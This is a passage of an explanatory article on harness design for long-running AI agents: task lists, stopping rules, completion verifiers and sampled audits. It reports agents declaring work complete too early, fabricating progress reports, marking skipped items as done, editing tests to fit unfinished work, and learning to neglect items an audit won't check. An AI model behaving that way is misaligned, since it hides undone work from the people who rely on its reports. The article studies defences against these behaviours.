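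The agent mainly loses the ability to compare items. Two invoices with the same number may each look fine alone. If the developer expects this problem, the agent can record each invoice's number, supplier and amount, and a program can search the records for duplicates. That doesn't work for connections nobody anticipated, such as a security flaw that arises only when two files interact. To find those, the agent needs to see related files together or reread its notes.

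When later items depend on earlier ones, each session also has to pass on its results. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes this problem in software projects. Without a step-by-step structure, the agent tried to build a whole application at once and often ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and repair the application. Anthropic's engineers therefore had each session work in small steps and leave a progress file and a history of code changes for the next.

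Newer models may not need this much structure. With Claude Opus 4.6, an engineer at Anthropic stopped dividing the work into separate features, and the model worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer removed one part of the harness at a time, because removing many at once had earlier made it hard to tell which parts mattered.

### Keeping the list outside the context

An agent that starts with an empty context has to work out what remains to be done. In Anthropic's software projects, a later session would sometimes see that some features already existed and declare the whole job done. So the engineers had the first session turn the user's request into a detailed list of requirements. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, this list had over 200 features, each initially marked as failing so that later sessions could tell what was missing.

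In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe building a similar list into agents that operate phone apps. Their system, ATMem, marks each item as remaining, finished or skipped, and the harness puts the current list into the prompt before every action. In one task, the agent had to delete three expenses from among many similar entries. With ordinary notes, it had the three names but no record of which expenses it had already deleted. It searched some of the same entries again and hit the limit of 100 steps. With ATMem, it finished in 31 steps.

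The researchers chose that example to illustrate the method, and their broader results are harder to interpret. On the easiest set of their own benchmark, which has many similar entries, their 8-billion-parameter model completed two of 32 tasks (6.2%), while the best rival model they tested without an external planner completed one (3.1%).

On AndroidWorld, a general benchmark of phone tasks, their model's success rate rose from 47.6% to 76.6%, but that gain includes the effect of extensive training. During training, the researchers also ran the same tasks with ATMem switched on and off, which is a better test of the list. Runs with the list consistently scored higher, although the model had already learned to work with a list.

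Maintaining a list takes extra output, and many tasks don't need one. Training that compared runs with and without ATMem, and penalised its use, reduced the share of AndroidWorld tasks in which the agent used the list from 45.7% to 31.9%. The agent's success rate rose from 74.8% to 76.6%.

A status list also doesn't stop an agent from ending too soon. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of MAI-UI-8B, a rival model without ATMem. The model got stuck repeating actions in 40.9% of the failures and declared the task complete too early in 21.9%. They expect item status to help mainly with repetition, since an agent can still end the task when its list shows unfinished items.

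### Telling the agent when to stop

The easiest remedy is a clearer instruction. OpenAI advises developers to define success criteria and stopping rules when they use GPT-5.5 for long-running work. For a list of 100 records, the stopping rule could be that the agent finishes only when every record has a verdict or a reason why the agent can't give one.

Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5.1 that it is working autonomously and that the user isn't watching. The same prompt instructs it to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and do any work it has promised there but not done. Anthropic reports that much of the effect comes from the opening statement about the absent user. That fits the case of Qwen3.7-Max, which handed control back to a user who wasn't there. However, the prompt may also make Claude ask fewer questions when a request is ambiguous.

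To prevent false reports, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends another instruction, which tells the model to check every claim of progress against a tool result before reporting it. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It would be useful to repeat OverclaimBench with this instruction, because Fable 5 often falsely claimed a full read there. However, accurate reporting alone wouldn't get the remaining work done.

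Showing search agents their remaining budget made them use more of it, but Anthropic recommends hiding the count of remaining tokens from Fable 5, because seeing it occasionally leads the model to trim its work or suggest a new session. If the harness has to show the count, Anthropic suggests also telling the model that it has plenty of room left.

Instructions haven't solved the problem, since Anthropic still lists it among the topics in its guides to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

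### Checking the work before the run can end

The harness can also keep an agent from finishing too soon. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for computer tasks that accepts an agent's claim to be done only after a separate check confirms it, using evidence such as files, spreadsheet cells or command output.

In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three annual conferences from 2013 to 2019, a total of 21 cells. It claimed to be finished after filling 8. The auditor rejected the claim, the agent continued, and the auditor accepted the result once all 21 cities were present. A comparison agent without the auditor left many cells blank and pasted a search query into another. But that agent ran out of steps, so stopping early doesn't explain its failure.

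The researchers also tested their verifier on 354 runs by Qwen3.5-27B, using the benchmark's own checker as the correct answer. The verifier accepted 81% of the runs that were really complete, while one that saw only screenshots accepted 67%. The first figure is the verifier's recall, R. The researchers also report its F1 score, 0.76, which combines recall with precision, P. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

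P = (0.76 × 0.81) / (2 × 0.81 − 0.76) ≈ 0.72.

More than a quarter of the runs it accepted had not been completed correctly, and it rejected about a fifth of the correctly completed runs. A false rejection makes the agent take extra steps and may lead it to spoil finished work.

The whole StructAgent harness raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on a set of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%. Agent S3, a rival harness that doesn't require a verifier to approve each update to a shared record of progress, reached 60.2% with the same model. This suggests that much of the gain may come from features other than StructAgent's strict checks. With MiniMax-M3, a stronger model, StructAgent raised the success rate by only 3.7 percentage points.

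A completion check also needs to allow for items that the agent can't finish, such as an invoice with no contract. Otherwise the agent may keep trying until its budget runs out, or invent a result to satisfy the check. The agent should be able to mark such an item as skipped, give a reason and leave the decision to a person.

Checking some requirements takes judgement, so a developer may use a second model as the checker. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of itself. The evaluator still needed several rounds of tuning, because in early runs it found real problems, then judged them unimportant and approved the work.

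In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making video games, both as a single agent and in a harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player. The harness produced a game that worked, but it cost over 20 times as much. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the evaluator wasn't the only difference. In a later project with Opus 4.6, the evaluator found that a music program's record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone.

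### Who ticks the boxes?

A checklist offers little protection if the agent marks its own items as finished. An agent that skips file 60 can still mark it as finished, just as it can claim to have read it. The false mark may make matters worse, because the agent will then skip the file in later sessions. In ATMem, the agent updates the status of each item itself. The certifying sentence in the Redwood Research essay had the same weakness, because the agent wrote it.

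The tick should therefore depend on evidence that the agent can't simply write itself. When the task is to read files, the harness can mark a file as read once every line has appeared in a logged tool result. It can mark the file as judged once the agent has recorded a verdict. The agent should not be able to edit either mark. This would expose skipped files and partial reading with almost no extra work, but it wouldn't show whether the agent used what it read.

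When the task is to change something, a passing test can be used to mark it as done, but the test only confirms what it checks. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app whose main purpose was to let users publish posts. Claude had written 140 tests, and 11 of them covered posts, but these only checked that pages appeared. None submitted a post through the app. Other tests that required existing posts created them through a shortcut that bypassed the page a user would see. A checklist linked to these tests could have shown posting as finished even if no user could post.

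Anthropic advises having the model write its tests before it starts work, and telling it that removing or editing them is unacceptable. This makes it harder for the model to change the tests to fit unfinished work. The model could still write weak tests, so a person should check that they cover the main purpose of each item. Storing the tests where the model can't change them is also safer than relying on the instruction.

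### Auditing a sample

Logs and tests can't catch every careless verdict, so someone may need to redo a sample of the items. Suppose an agent marks 100 items as done, but it didn't really do ten of them, and all ten are among the last 20. An auditor who checks ten items at random from the whole list will miss all ten bad ones with probability

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33.

If the auditor instead draws ten items from the last 20, they will miss every bad item only if they pick exactly the ten good ones, which has a 1 in 184,756 chance. With a random sample of the whole list, the auditor would have to check 25 items to reduce the chance of a miss below 5%.

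But checking only the end is risky if the agent can predict it. The agent might find the rule in its prompt or in the harness's files, then work carefully on the last 20 items and neglect the rest. Rewarding agents in training for passing such an audit could have the same effect even if they never reason about the rule, just as a grader that reads only the first ten items could train them to neglect later ones. Early items can also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the auditor should sample both early and late items.

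The table gives the chance that each audit misses all ten bad items.

| Items checked | All ten are among the last 20 | All ten are among the first 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the whole list | 33% | 33% |
| 10 from the last 20 | Less than 0.001% | 100% |
| 5 from the first 80 and 5 from the last 20 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 15 from the first 80 and 5 from the last 20 | 1.6% | 11% |

With ten checks, the divided sample is very likely to catch a problem at the end of the list, but it is weaker than a random sample if the problem is earlier. Ten more checks of early items make it stronger in both cases. The auditor should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which items will be checked, and should use the log to determine which items the agent did last.

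The auditor also has to weight the results, because the divided sample includes a larger share of the late items than of the early ones. Suppose all five early items checked are fine, but three of the five late ones are undone. The best estimate is that 60% of the last 20 items, or 12, are undone. Applying the sample's overall rate of 30% to all 100 items would give 30, which is too high. Five checks are too few to make the estimate precise, so the auditor should have all of the last 20 items redone.
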